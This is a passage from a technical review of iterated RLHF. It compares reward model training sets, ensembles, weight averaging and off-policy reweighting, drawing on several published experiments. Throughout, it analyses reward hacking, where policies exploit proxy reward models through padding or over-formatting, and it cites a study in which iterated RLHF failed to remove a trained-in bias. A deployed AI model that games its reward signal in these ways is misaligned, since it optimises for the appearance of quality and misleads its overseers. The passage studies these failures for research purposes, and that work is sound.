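In one case, the MMD and the gold score gave different rankings. The MMD stayed consistently low in the final round when the reward model was trained on only the latest data, but the runs that used all the data achieved higher gold scores. The MMD helps find disagreements that the averages miss, though the gold scores are a better basis for choosing between methods.

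### Whether the gains really level off

Wolf and colleagues conclude that improvements begin to plateau after three rounds. However, four rounds provide only three gains to compare, and only the last gain comes after the third round. From that one gain, it is hard to tell whether the true score has reached its ceiling or is still growing slowly.

Some slowing is expected because each round adds the same number of comparisons, so the training set doubles in round two, grows by half in round three and grows by a third in round four. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best achievable score grew with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the true score grew the same way, going from 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons would add 56 per cent as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 would add 39 per cent as much. If it grew with log M instead, the figures would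 be 58 and 42 per cent. Gains can therefore shrink quickly even if the true score has no ceiling. Under log M, doubling the total number of comparisons every round would give the same gain each time.

Proxy size probably matters as well. Wolf and colleagues found that 160-million-parameter proxies consistently gave higher gold scores than 70-million-parameter ones, with the largest differences when the reward function combined several proxies. Even the larger proxies are much smaller than the gold model, and two sizes are too few to establish whether the gains would continue for more rounds with a much larger proxy.

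The earlier reward model, which can only represent straight lines, shows how limited capacity can stop progress. Comparisons between short answers gave the line a slope of plus two, and comparisons between long ones gave it a slope of minus two. Training on equal numbers of both gives a slope of zero. The model then no longer rewards padding, but it also cannot move the policy from 100 words, where quality is 3, to the ideal of 200 words, where quality is 4. Adding more comparisons of both kinds in the same proportion would leave the slope at zero.

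Gauthier and colleagues found a more serious effect of limited capacity in experiments with small neural networks. Repeated retraining was particularly likely to reinforce the reward model's errors when the model could not represent the true utility. Wolf and colleagues' baseline improved over the rounds, so this effect did not dominate in their experiments, but it could have reduced the gain.

The prompts may be another limit. Wolf and colleagues tested two ways of sampling equally from all rounds. One allowed a prompt to appear several times, and the other included every prompt exactly once, which suggests that the same 1,000 instructions were used in every round. If so, drawing 250 comparisons at random from each of four rounds would cover about 680 different instructions on average, compared with 1,000 in the version without repeats. Gold scores differed modestly, and full coverage had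 a slight advantage between 100 and 250 nats. Wolf and colleagues infer that repeated prompts matter little. Their test does not show what would happen with 4,000 different instructions, which might expose errors that the first 1,000 do not.

The policy's sampling can also limit what the reward model learns. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if a policy gives the best response a small probability, sampling from the policy may never produce it. Each round here yields 2,000 responses for comparison. A kind of answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing among them. If labellers never see it, the reward model's training data contains no direct evidence of its value, and PPO is unlikely to make it more common. Further rounds can then refine the kinds of answer the policy already gives without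 finding a better one.

The simulated labeller makes the task easier than it would be with people, so the plateau may come sooner. Reversing a quarter of labels at random halves the average difference between the preferred and rejected options, so detecting a small difference takes about four times as many comparisons. A reward model might then learn about as much from 4,000 noisy comparisons as from 1,000 clean ones, and the gains could continue for longer from a lower starting point. The lack of noise is probably not the cause of the plateau, but it makes the number of rounds before the plateau a poor guide to how many there would be with human labellers.

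The gap may also narrow partly because the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes. This is a particular concern at 200 nats, where the responses may be unlike the gold model's training data too.

Finally, the policy could write at most 256 new tokens per response. It could still pad short answers, but not to the lengths a commercial system allows. Longer responses might give the policy more ways to exploit a reward model, and the gap after four rounds could then be larger than it was here.

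Of these explanations, the equal additions of data and the small proxies have the most direct support. Equal additions enlarge the dataset by a smaller proportion each round, and reward models have improved slowly with data elsewhere. The comparison of the two proxy sizes supports the other explanation. Training the same policy directly against the gold model for 6,000 steps could test whether the policy itself is the limit. If it scored about the same as the fourth-round policy, better reward models would help little, whereas a much higher score would mean that the proxies were still limiting performance.

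### Larger experiments with several rounds

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop at Google DeepMind with much larger policies and reward models, each with about 9 billion parameters. Their simulated labeller is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It also makes errors, because it samples each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

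One of their methods, periodic RLHF, closely matches Wolf and colleagues' baseline. In each round, the policy collects 25,600 comparisons in 400 batches of 64. A new reward model then trains on all comparisons so far, and a new policy trains starting from the SFT policy. The 200,000 distinct training prompts are enough for seven full rounds and most of an eighth. The first round has more than six times as many comparisons as Wolf and colleagues' last round.

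Asghari and colleagues compared periodic RLHF with offline RLHF, which collects every comparison from the SFT policy before training. Periodic RLHF performed better with the same number of comparisons, so more data cannot explain the difference. This supports the view that comparisons of a recent policy's responses are more useful than further comparisons of the SFT policy's. They add that shorter rounds increase the advantage but need more computation, because both models must train from scratch each time.

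Whether the gains level off at this scale is less clear. Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's answer to the SFT policy's. They fitted an equation to it for offline RLHF and for their most efficient method, which updates both models after every batch and asks for comparisons where the reward model is most uncertain. With the constants renamed to avoid confusion with the earlier laws, the equation is

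w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/c)^(−g),

where n is the number of comparisons and c and g come from the fit. With an invented g of 0.1, each doubling of n reduces the share of comparisons that the policy loses by about 7 per cent. Equal additions of data therefore bring smaller and smaller gains, but the win rate never stops rising.

This is weak evidence against a plateau because the equation can only describe a curve that approaches 1, so the fit assumes there is no lower ceiling. Asghari and colleagues also did not fit it to periodic RLHF. Conversely, the win rate could appear to level off while a policy's lead in reward doubled, since a lead of 3 points gives a win rate of 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998.

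The experiment also does not measure how overoptimisation changes from round to round. For offline RLHF, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on separate test prompts. They did much the same for periodic RLHF. This discards any later version whose true score has fallen. The results support the claim that repeated collection improves the policy, but they do not replicate the narrowing gap between proxy and gold scores.

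When both models continued training after every batch, without restarts, earlier algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. The signal is otherwise the reward model's probability that a response beats its rival, minus one half. Ever shorter rounds may therefore not help without other changes to the training.

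Diminishing returns also appeared in image generation. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) describes several rounds of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the generator on preference pairs without PPO. Each round updated the reward model with images from the latest generator. The reward model improved every time, but the gains became marginal after multiple rounds. The preferred examples always came from a fixed set of target images, which limited what further rounds could add and makes the setup only loosely comparable to language models whose outputs are labelled by people.

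Retraining can also leave a specific fault in place while average quality improves. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better answers when those answers contained a certain bias, and found that iterated RLHF could not fully remove the bias without making the responses worse.

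## Carrying preference data and reward models over from earlier rounds

By round four, a developer has four sets of preferences and four reward models. In their baseline, Wolf and colleagues trained the newest reward model on all the preferences and optimised the policy against that model alone. They compared this with using smaller training sets, and with reward functions that combine reward models from several rounds. No alternative beat training on all the preferences, although two came close when the reward models were larger.

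### Which preferences to train on

In the comparison of training sets, every round restarted from the SFT policy, and PPO maximised the newest reward model's score. All three training sets prevented the collapse seen in round one at high KL divergences. Training on all the data gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. The ranking of all three sets was already the same in round two. Whether the equal sample covered every prompt made little difference. The equal sample also came between the other two in how quickly the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed.

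Preferences from earlier rounds could have harmed the runs that used all the data, as they harmed the linear reward model, whose slope was zero. Those runs still performed best, so any harm was smaller than the benefit.

Old preferences stay useful partly because the gold model never changes, so a label from round one is just as accurate in round four. In the online RLHF procedure in the theory text *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each iteration likewise adds a new comparison to the dataset and fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Human labels, however, can go out of date. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a chat model at Meta, over which the questions they asked annotators changed.

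Restarting from the SFT policy may be another reason older data help. The round-four policy starts as the SFT policy and moves away from it over 6,000 steps, so the reward model has to score responses from every stage of training. The latest data come only from the end of round three's training. The equal sample includes 250 comparisons between SFT responses and the all-data set includes 1,000, which could explain part of their advantage. If so, old data should matter less when each round continues from the previous round's policy, because the policy never returns to the early stages. The comparison only used restarts, so it cannot test this.

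### More comparisons or fresher ones

In round four, the all-data reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons and the other two on 1,000. Wolf and colleagues attribute the all-data model's lead to the quantity of data, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. Arranging the results by both quantity and freshness makes their effects easier to separate.

| Policies that wrote the responses | 1,000 comparisons | 4,000 comparisons |
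|---|---|---|
| SFT policy only | Round one: the gold score collapses | Not tested |
| Round-three policy only | Latest data only: no collapse | Not tested |
| SFT policy and the policies of rounds one to three | Equal sample: no collapse, slightly higher gold scores | All data: no collapse, highest gold scores |

The left-hand column isolates the effect of fresh comparisons. The latest-only reward model in round four was trained on as many comparisons, and for as many updates, as the reward model in round one. Both policies started from the SFT policy, so the main difference was which policy had written the responses. The round-one policy collapsed but the round-four policy did not, which is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, though the latest-only result comes from only four seeds. The result also suggests that the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which Gao and colleagues'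 reward models learned almost nothing, does not apply to these models.

The bottom row comes close to isolating the effect of data quantity. The equal sample and the all-data set both draw a quarter of their comparisons from each round, but the all-data set is four times as large. Its lead over the equal sample therefore can't come from fresher data. Longer training could explain part of the lead, because five passes over four times as many comparisons means four times as many updates. The responses also differ slightly, because they come from each run's own policies.

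The experiment did not include a run with 4,000 comparisons that all came from the SFT policy. A researcher could test this by sampling four pairs of SFT responses for each of the 1,000 instructions, labelling them with the gold model, training one reward model for five passes and running PPO once for 6,000 steps. This would take less compute than any of the four-round runs. If the gold score still collapsed at around 200 nats, extra comparisons from the SFT policy could not replace fresh ones from later policies. If the curve matched round four of the all-data runs, a developer could collect all the labels at the start and skip the later rounds.

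A result between these two seems most likely. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on 46,000 comparisons between SFT responses, more than ten times as many as the missing control would have used, and PPO still overoptimised a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels reversed, preventing this required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. So having many SFT comparisons does not eliminate overoptimisation, although noisy labels and a larger policy may have made it worse in that experiment. In Asghari and colleagues' larger experiment, which had an equivalent control, collecting comparisons in rounds worked better.

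### Comparing old responses with new ones

Both answers in each AlpacaFarm pair come from the same policy, so even the all-data set contains no direct comparisons between early and late answers, though some more recent methods do include them.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop that updates the reward model with comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one. It considers three training sets: preferences from the first iteration, the new comparisons between policies, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, the older preferences are hypothesised to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier, while the newer ones help the reward model keep up with the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, every reward model starts from the same base checkpoint, so it has nothing from earlier rounds to forget,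 but leaving out the old preferences has much the same effect.

In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train groups of language models to work together. They pair each solution from the current group with one from a comparator, which can be an earlier checkpoint, and keep the preference pairs whose winning solutions scored highest. Their method with a learned reward model generally beat direct preference optimisation, but its results could vary widely when preference data were limited or when the comparator differed greatly from the current group. Comparisons with a much earlier checkpoint may therefore be less useful than comparisons with a recent one. The reason may be that a much better policy wins nearly every comparison, so the labels provide little information about which of its own answers are best.

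Nie and colleagues at Meta train their preference models on consolidated preference data from a pipeline that accumulates responses over successive deployments. They also fine-tune the policy on high-scoring responses, but they rebuild that dataset from the most recent user traffic at every update. Old data are more useful to the reward model because it can learn from bad answers as well as good ones, whereas a policy that imitates its training data needs good ones.

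### What it costs to keep everything

Every option needs the same number of new labels, so using all the data only adds compute for training the reward model. The training set grows from 1,000 comparisons in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth, so the four sets add up to 10,000, against 4,000 for the fixed-size sets. Because the compute for each round grows linearly, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. After ten rounds with 1,000 new comparisons each, the totals would be 55,000 and 10,000.

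Training the reward models takes few updates in the AlpacaFarm experiment. Over four rounds, the reward models trained on all the data need about 1,560 updates and those trained on a fixed amount of data need 625, while the policy goes through 24,000 PPO steps. Saving reward model updates would matter more for a commercial developer with very large reward models and many rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried to get the same benefit with less training by keeping the old reward models and combining them with the newest one.

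### Three ways to combine reward models

Let R₁, …, R_k be the proxy reward models from rounds 1 to k, and let φ₁, …, φ_k be their parameters. The mean ensemble's score is:

R(prompt, response) = ( R₁(prompt, response) + … + R_k(prompt, response) ) / k.

Worst-case optimisation uses:

R(prompt, response) = min{ R₁(prompt, response), …, R_k(prompt, response) }.

Weight averaging gives one reward model with the parameters:

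φ = ( φ₁ + … + φ_k ) / k.

Suppose three reward models score three answers to the furniture question. The round-one model overrates padding. The round-three model has learned to penalise padding but overrates headers and bold text.

| Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Padded | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
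| Over-formatted | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

PPO would push the policy towards the over-formatted answer if it used only the newest reward model. Using the mean of the three models' scores corrects this but brings the padding back, because the round-one model's error is so large. Worst-case optimisation favours the short answer, since each of the other answers gets a low score from at least one model. It would fail if all three models overrated the same answer.

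The result of weight averaging depends on the models' parameters, so it can't be calculated from the scores in the table alone. If the score were a weighted sum of features, averaging the weights would give the mean score. Neural networks multiply parameters together, so the weight-averaged model's score can differ from the mean. Suppose three reward models each multiply a feature of the response by two parameters, which are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). For a response whose feature equals 1, their scores are 3, 4 and 3, with a mean of 3.33. The averaged parameters are (2, 2), so the weight-averaged model gives a score of 4.

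Only weight averaging clearly needs less computation than training on all the data, because an ensemble has to run every member during PPO. If PPO makes four passes over each set of 256 responses in batches of 32, as Wolf and colleagues' settings suggest, the 6,000 steps in each round require about 48,000 responses. Scoring these with the extra members adds 288,000 model runs over four rounds. Training on all the data adds 6,000 comparisons, or 60,000 responses over five passes. Even if training on a response takes three times as much computation as scoring one, the ensemble needs more computation overall.

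Some ensembles require less computation because their members share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which the members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added parameters known as LoRA. It cites an earlier comparison in which the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors). An ensemble of reward models carried over from earlier rounds would save computation this way only if every round left the shared network unchanged.

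### Earlier results from a single round

All three methods come from work on single-round RLHF. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the examples. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were reversed. With PPO, worst-case optimisation reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). They also tested the mean score minus a multiple of the variance between members as the reward, which did about as well. With a multiplier of 0.5, this reward would also be higher for the short answer in the table above.

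Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles that shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained from different seeds. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, outputs chosen by the mean score of a separately pretrained ensemble beat the SFT policy's outputs 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for the average single model. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores.

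Neither kind of ensemble stopped errors that all its members shared. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' datasets, about 8 per cent of the answers were lists, and the share was similar for preferred and rejected answers. After RLHF against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. They suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

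Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced weight averaging of reward models in *WARM*. They trained several reward models on the same preferences with different settings and data orders, in some cases starting from different checkpoints of one SFT run. In summarisation, a policy trained against the averaged model had a 79.4 per cent win rate over one trained against a single reward model. Averaging more models delayed the fall in true score. They also found that weight averaging reduced memorisation of wrong labels, whereas averaging the models' scores did not.

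### The same methods over four rounds

With reward models of 70 million parameters, combining models from different rounds helped little. Up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats, the mean ensemble, the weight average and the newest reward model alone produced similar gold scores. Beyond that, neither combination significantly outperformed the newest model, although weight averaging differed somewhat from the ensemble at intermediate divergences. All three methods still improved greatly between rounds one and four. Training on the preference data from all rounds remained the best option.

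At 160 million parameters, the mean ensemble and worst-case optimisation gained more than the other methods. Wolf and colleagues found that both approached the all-data baseline's gold scores by round four, but did not report that either exceeded them.

Several features of the experiment made it hard for the ensembles to do well. The aim was to avoid retraining on all the data, so each member was presumably trained on only the 1,000 comparisons from its own round, a quarter of the 4,000 available by the final round. Coste and colleagues deliberately gave every member the full dataset, because less data made the individual models worse. They also found that going from three members to four noticeably improved results, while adding more helped little, but an ensemble that gains one member per round has four only in the final round.

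The KL penalty was also 100 times weaker than the one Coste and colleagues' worst-case optimisation had needed to eliminate overoptimisation. The gold labels contained no noise, although ensembles had helped most with noisy labels and weight averaging has its particular advantage there. The results at 70 million parameters are therefore a fair test of a lower-compute substitute for the all-data set, but the conditions were unfavourable for testing ensembles in general.

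Larger members may help because they learn more from their 1,000 comparisons. If each model learns little, combining four of them still gives an inaccurate reward. The minimum depends especially on good members, since one bad model can determine the score. If four members have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the error of their mean has a quarter of the variance of a single model's error, and the error of their minimum has about half. Worst-case optimisation, which uses the minimum, is therefore more cautious but gives a noisier reward than the mean, though the noise matters less once the members are accurate.

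### Why another round is different from another seed

Reward models that differ only by seed are trained on the same responses, so they should be about equally accurate. When their scores for a response diverge, that response is probably unlike their training data. Averaging the models reduces the part of the error that comes from randomness in training.

Reward models from different rounds are accurate on different responses. The round-one model was trained only on SFT responses, while the round-two model's training data includes the padded answers that the first model rewarded. When their scores for a padded answer differ, the newer model is probably right. Averaging their scores gives both models equal weight, which dilutes the correction from the new labels.

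This difference can also be an advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles fail when their members make the same mistakes, and models from different rounds may make more varied mistakes than models from different seeds. The straight-line reward models show how worst-case optimisation could use this. The first model learned from answers of 50 to 150 words and the second from answers of 250 to 350 words. If L is the length in hundreds of words, their best-fitting lines are

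R₁ = 0.92 + 2L and R₂ = 8.92 − 2L.

The mean of R₁ and R₂ is 4.92 at every length, so training against it doesn't push the policy towards longer or shorter responses. Averaging the parameters gives the same flat line. The minimum equals R₁ up to 200 words, where the lines cross, and R₂ after that. A policy trained against the minimum would settle at 200 words, which is the ideal length, even though neither reward model can represent an ideal length by itself.

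But this result depends on the heights of the two lines, which ordinary preference training does not determine. For example, subtracting 2 from every R₂ score leaves the second model's loss unchanged but makes the lines cross at 150 words. Subtracting 6 instead makes them cross at 50 words, where quality is only 1.75. Such shifts don't affect the mean's ranking of answers to the same prompt, because they change every answer's mean by the same amount.

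Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant can vary between prompts, which makes the minimum meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This works for members that train on the same pairs, but it would centre members from different rounds on their own round's answers. The average answer of every round would then get the same score, even if the later answers were better. Comparisons between the policies of different rounds could supply the missing information. Wolf and colleagues define worst-case optimisation as the plain minimum and mention no correction for these constants, so some of the difference between its results at the two model sizes could come from arbitrary offsets between the members' scores.

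Worst-case optimisation has another weakness when the ensemble includes old reward models, because their errors can hold back later progress. Suppose round three produces a new kind of answer that really is better, and the newest reward model gives it a score of 4. If the round-one model was trained on nothing like it and gives it 0.5, the answer's worst-case score is 0.5, and PPO will steer the policy away from it. Every additional round adds another model that can cause this problem.

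Weight averaging has a different requirement, which Ramé and colleagues call linear mode connectivity. A model whose parameters lie between those of two others must be at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies. For example, a model halfway between one with 70 per cent accuracy and one with 60 per cent must be at least 65 per cent accurate. They found that this held for reward models with shared pretraining. To encourage it, they trained the output layer separately before fine-tuning the whole model.

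Wolf and colleagues' reward models share their pretraining but start with a random output layer. If this layer differs between rounds, the rest of the network may adapt to it in incompatible ways. In the two-parameter example, the models (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a score of 4, but averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), which scores every response zero. Averaging did not do this much damage in the experiment, where the weight-averaged models performed about as well as the newest model alone.

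A related result in *WARM* suggests that old reward models may be poor candidates for averaging. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model training run, which saves computation, worked less well than averaging models from separate runs. They concluded that early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar to each other. Reward models from early rounds differ from later ones, but they are also less accurate on the current policy's responses.

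Coste and colleagues ended their study by asking whether ensembles would help as much when developers periodically retrain the reward model. The four-round experiment is not quite a test of this, because it also changed the ensemble members from reward models trained with different seeds to reward models from different rounds. A direct test would be to train several reward models with different seeds in every round, each on all the preferences collected so far, and compare their ensemble with the single model trained on all the data.

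## Correcting the reward model without new human labels

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer might try to keep the reward model accurate on the current policy's responses using only labels collected before training. The most direct way is to give more weight to some of the old comparisons.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It uses importance weighting, a statistical technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. For example, if young people make up 10 per cent of a survey's respondents but 20 per cent of the population, each young respondent gets a weight of 2. In OCRM, the sample is the SFT policy's responses, and the population is the responses the current policy would generate.

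Let A and B be the two responses in an old comparison, π_SFT the policy that wrote them and π the current policy. The comparison's weight is

w = ( π(A) × π(B) ) / ( π_SFT(A) × π_SFT(B) ).

The formula omits the label because a labeller's preference between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. To retrain the reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's cross-entropy loss by its weight.

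Suppose PPO has made the policy four times as likely as the SFT policy to write padded answers to the furniture question, and half as likely to write short ones.

| Old comparison | Weight | Weight raised to the power 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9986 |
| One short and one padded answer | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1.0007 |
| Two padded answers | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1.0028 |

The weights in the middle column make a comparison between two padded answers count 64 times as much as one between two short answers. A reward model too small to be accurate everywhere therefore becomes more accurate on the padded answers that the policy now writes.

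The full procedure is as follows:

1. Label pairs of responses from the SFT policy and train a reward model on them as usual.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for 100,000 responses.
3. Compute every old comparison's weight under the current policy, and retrain the reward model with these weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference policy for the KL penalty. Reset the optimiser and PPO's value function, which estimates how much reward to expect.
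5. Continue PPO from the current policy for another 100,000 responses, then return to step 3.

A stage consists of one reward model and the PPO training against it, so with two stages the reward model is retrained once. The distribution-shift argument implies that it should be retrained after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, weighted retraining approaches the lowest loss the reward model can reach on the current policy's responses. The error their guarantee allows grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A W of 10 therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons as a W of 1 for the same guarantee.

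In language models, the raw weights can be enormous, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy is 10 per cent more likely to write each token of two 100-token responses, the weight is 1.1 to the power 200, or about 190 million. A few comparisons would then determine the whole reward model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights. If P is the probability of the pair under the current policy and P_SFT its probability under the SFT policy, their language-model experiments used

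w = ( P / (0.9 P_SFT + 0.1 P) )^0.001.

### Win rates after two and three stages

Most of the experiments trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. It also judged the final policies by their win rate, the share of posts for which the policy's summary beat the dataset's reference summary.

Ackermann and colleagues ran the Pythia 1B experiment with three seeds, each with its own SFT policy and preference data. The average win rate was 62.9 per cent for PPO, 71.4 per cent for two-stage OCRM and 73.6 per cent for three-stage OCRM, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since PPO used 300,000 responses, as many as three-stage OCRM and more than two-stage OCRM. The other experiments had one seed each.

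| Task and policy | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

(The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used GRPO, which replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.)

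The gains were large in summarisation but only about two to four points on the chat task, a shortened version of AlpacaFarm. They also levelled off in a longer single-seed run with Pythia 1B, where the win rate rose from 71.7 per cent after three stages to 74.4 after four and 74.9 after five.

The summarisation result does not depend on one particular gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the evaluation, the win rate was 57.0 per cent for PPO and 70.4 per cent for three stages. Using three stages added fairly little time, taking 653 minutes on eight A100 processors compared with 549 for PPO, because retraining the reward model is much faster than generating responses for PPO.

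### Whether the weights cause the gain

Besides reweighting the data, OCRM retrains the reward model, changes the reference policy and resets the value function and optimiser. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the changed KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
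| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference added 7.9 points, even though the policy was still training against the original reward model. That is 88 per cent of the gain from two stages and 65 per cent of the gain from three. The weights, the retraining and the resets together account for the remaining 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 points with three. A 1.1-point difference on one seed is well within the variation between runs.

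Moving the reference lets the policy change more, so a weaker KL penalty might have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of the coefficient β below PPO's default of 0.05. The best of them improved PPO's gold score, but not to OCRM's level. They ran this test only after the main comparison, which used 0.05 for PPO. Since 0.03 gave PPO a higher gold score than 0.05, part of OCRM's lead in the main comparison may come from an imperfectly tuned baseline. They did not tune β for OCRM either.

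The weights were nearly uniform. With an exponent of 0.001, a pair that is e^50 times as likely under the current policy (a log-ratio of 50 nats) gets a weight of only 1.05. In the main experiments, the mixture in the denominator caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent is applied, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. Pairs that the policy had become less likely to write could lose more weight, falling to 0.95 at a log-ratio of −50 and 0.67 at −400. Still, changing the weight of most comparisons by a few per cent seems unlikely to change a reward model much.

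Ackermann and colleagues also varied the exponent, using two stages and no mixture. PPO's win rate in these runs was 64.4 per cent.

| Exponent | Weight at a log-ratio of 50 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 4.48 | 72.2% |

Stronger weighting did not raise the win rate. The higher variance of better-targeted weights could have cancelled out their benefit, but the results would look much the same if the weights had no effect.

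Setting the exponent to zero would show whether the weights help, because it makes every weight 1 and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this control. Retraining without weights could help by itself, because reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds make somewhat different errors. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model may therefore lose that reward under the second. If unweighted retraining also averaged about 73.6 per cent across several seeds after three stages, the developer could skip the weights.

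Retraining every 10,000 responses also gave much worse results than retraining every 100,000, although the theory favours retraining more often. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this happened because the value function starts afresh at each stage and is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses. That explanation is plausible, and it means the experiment provides little evidence for or against the weights.

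The best evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point in a square. The reward model had only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. After retraining, the reward model ranked points near the current policy more accurately, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. But the initial policy covered much of the square, so the old data included points from the regions that later policies moved to. A language model's old data may not include any responses similar to those it produces later.

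### Errors that old comparisons cannot reveal

Reweighting can't correct errors on responses that are absent from the old data. In the earlier straight-line reward model, all the SFT policy's answers are shorter than the ideal 200 words, so the longer answer in every pair is better. Giving more weight to the longest answers reduces the best-fitting slope from two points per hundred words towards one, but no set of weights can make it negative, so the policy would still learn to write 300-word answers.

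Formally, the method requires only that the SFT policy could have written whatever the current policy writes. Language models satisfy this because they give every possible response a nonzero probability. But a rare kind of response may never appear in a finite dataset. The summarisation data contained about 557,000 responses, so a kind of response that the SFT policy writes once in a million times has a 57 per cent chance of being missing. If PPO then makes that kind of response common, the method has no old comparisons of it to reweight.

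The developer must also know how likely the SFT policy was to generate each response in the preference data, which rules out data from unknown sources. In iterated RLHF, the developer could save each round's policy and compute these probabilities, but Ackermann and colleagues leave data from several policies to future work.

### Learning from unlabelled responses

Sampling responses from the current policy takes little effort compared with labelling them. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with RLP-SPG, an existing method that samples new responses and labels them automatically. RLP-SPG generates ten responses to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as preferred over one from another group. Their implementation of RLP-SPG averaged 57.1 per cent in the main Pythia 1B comparison, below PPO, and varied widely between seeds. If PPO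 has already made a bad answer common, the largest group may consist of that answer, and the automatic labels would reinforce it.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses new responses without labelling them. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. The ordinary output learns from the old labelled comparisons. The critic learns to tell old responses from new ones using the network's internal representations (embeddings), while the rest of the network learns to make the two sets of embeddings indistinguishable. The difference between the critic's average scores for the two sets estimates their Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

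In the padding example, DIAL could train the network to represent padded answers the same way as short ones. The reward model could then no longer reward padding, but it also could not penalise it, though a human labeller might.

Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change between similar responses. The distance in the proof is between the responses themselves, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network could match the embeddings wrongly. If good new responses end up looking like bad old ones, the reward model will score them badly even though the distance is small.

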